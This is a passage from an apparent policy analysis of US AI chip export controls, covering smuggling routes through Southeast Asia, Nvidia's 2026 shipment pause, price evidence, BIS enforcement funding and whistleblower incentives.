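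An operator who needed chips only for inference could also split a cluster of 330,000 H100e over about 436 sites, keeping each site below the 12 million TPP threshold. BIS's approach to linked data centers would help because, according to A&O Shearman, it covers sites that share workloads over a network. An operator who sent users' requests to whichever site was free would therefore legally be running one large cluster, but the enforcer would still have to discover that the sites were linked.

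### Malaysia's rules and the pause in shipments

American checks in Southeast Asia depend on local help, and Malaysia had few rules of its own. It required a permit to export American AI chips, but The Rakyat Post reports that it acknowledged in November 2026 that it had no specific law to stop buyers from physically re-exporting them. A permit rule also has little effect on someone who declares a server as electric components. Malaysian customs officers caught two such consignments in 2026 by inspecting the goods.

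Malaysia has since told data centers that use chips of five nanometers or below to follow the new US rule. That threshold covers the H100 and its successors but not the A100, a seven-nanometer chip. Thailand promised to scrutinize data centers that import high-end chips and to act against re-exports, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*. Singapore plans to negotiate trusted access to advanced chips for its companies.

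The Financial Times reported on November 26 that Dell, Super Micro and other server makers had told customers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia wasn't allowing their orders to ship. The Thaiger reported that Nvidia had paused shipments while it worked out how to comply with the license requirement. Neither outlet said how long the pause would last. While it continues, smugglers in those countries can divert only chips that are already there or that arrive through unauthorized channels.

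### Fewer shipments or new routes

Prices are the main evidence that enforcement is closing the gap. In December 2026, a server with eight B300s cost more than five times as much in yuan as it had a year earlier, and the increase began around the time of the Super Micro charges. Licenses, Nvidia's shorter customer list and location checks have since made the largest known routes harder to use.

But high prices also finance new routes. If servers sold for four times their original price, the upper end of the December estimates, a smuggler could lose three out of four and still break even. The trade would remain profitable even if enforcement stopped half of all shipments, as long as buyers kept paying such prices.

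The trade can move to countries the new rule doesn't cover. C4ADS traced shipments through Malaysia, Vietnam and India, and Vietnam and India are not among the rule's five countries. The Keelung servers allegedly left from Taiwan, some through Japan. BIS can add countries to its list, but it first has to notice that the trade has moved.

The rule on remote access could also turn rented chips into smuggled ones. According to The Thaiger, IFP expected about 75 percent of China's overseas AI computing to be in Southeast Asia by the end of 2026. That share of ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million H100e would be about 770,000 H100e. If data centers there lost their Chinese customers, they would have idle chips that were worth far more in China. If a tenth of these chips moved, smugglers would gain 77,000 H100e, almost as much as they moved in two months at the 2025 rate.

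BIS has little money to follow such shifts. In June 2025, CNAS estimated BIS's enforcement budget at $55 million, less than half of the $140 million that smugglers had probably earned from three reported cases. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, $55 million would pay for about 220 people to enforce controls on all kinds of goods in every country. The White House asked for a total BIS budget of $313 million for the 2026 fiscal year, up from $191 million. CNAS argued that the increase would probably pay for itself, because several of the 2024 smuggling cases could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million.

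Informants could be cheaper than inspectors, and they might help find chips inside China. Dozens of people must know about a scheme as large as the one in the Super Micro case. CNAS recommended a reward program modeled on that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of a penalty. A $200 million penalty would bring a reward of $20 million to $60 million. On May 20, 2026, the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill to encourage whistleblowing, but the bill tracker wtfvote.us lists no further progress.

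In late 2026, the trade seems more likely to have slowed than to have only changed routes, because rerouting alone would not have left Shenzhen dealers short of B300s. That evidence concerns new arrivals, not the chips already in China. Public sources probably tie only hundreds of chips in China to a named owner or site, including 300 to 400 at the Shanghai data center, 32 linked to China Telecom and 56 bought by universities. Epoch AI's central estimates imply that about 449,000 had arrived by the end of 2025. The identified chips came to light through loan filings, an exposed monitoring tool and public procurement records, and none through a license, a customer check or a location signal.
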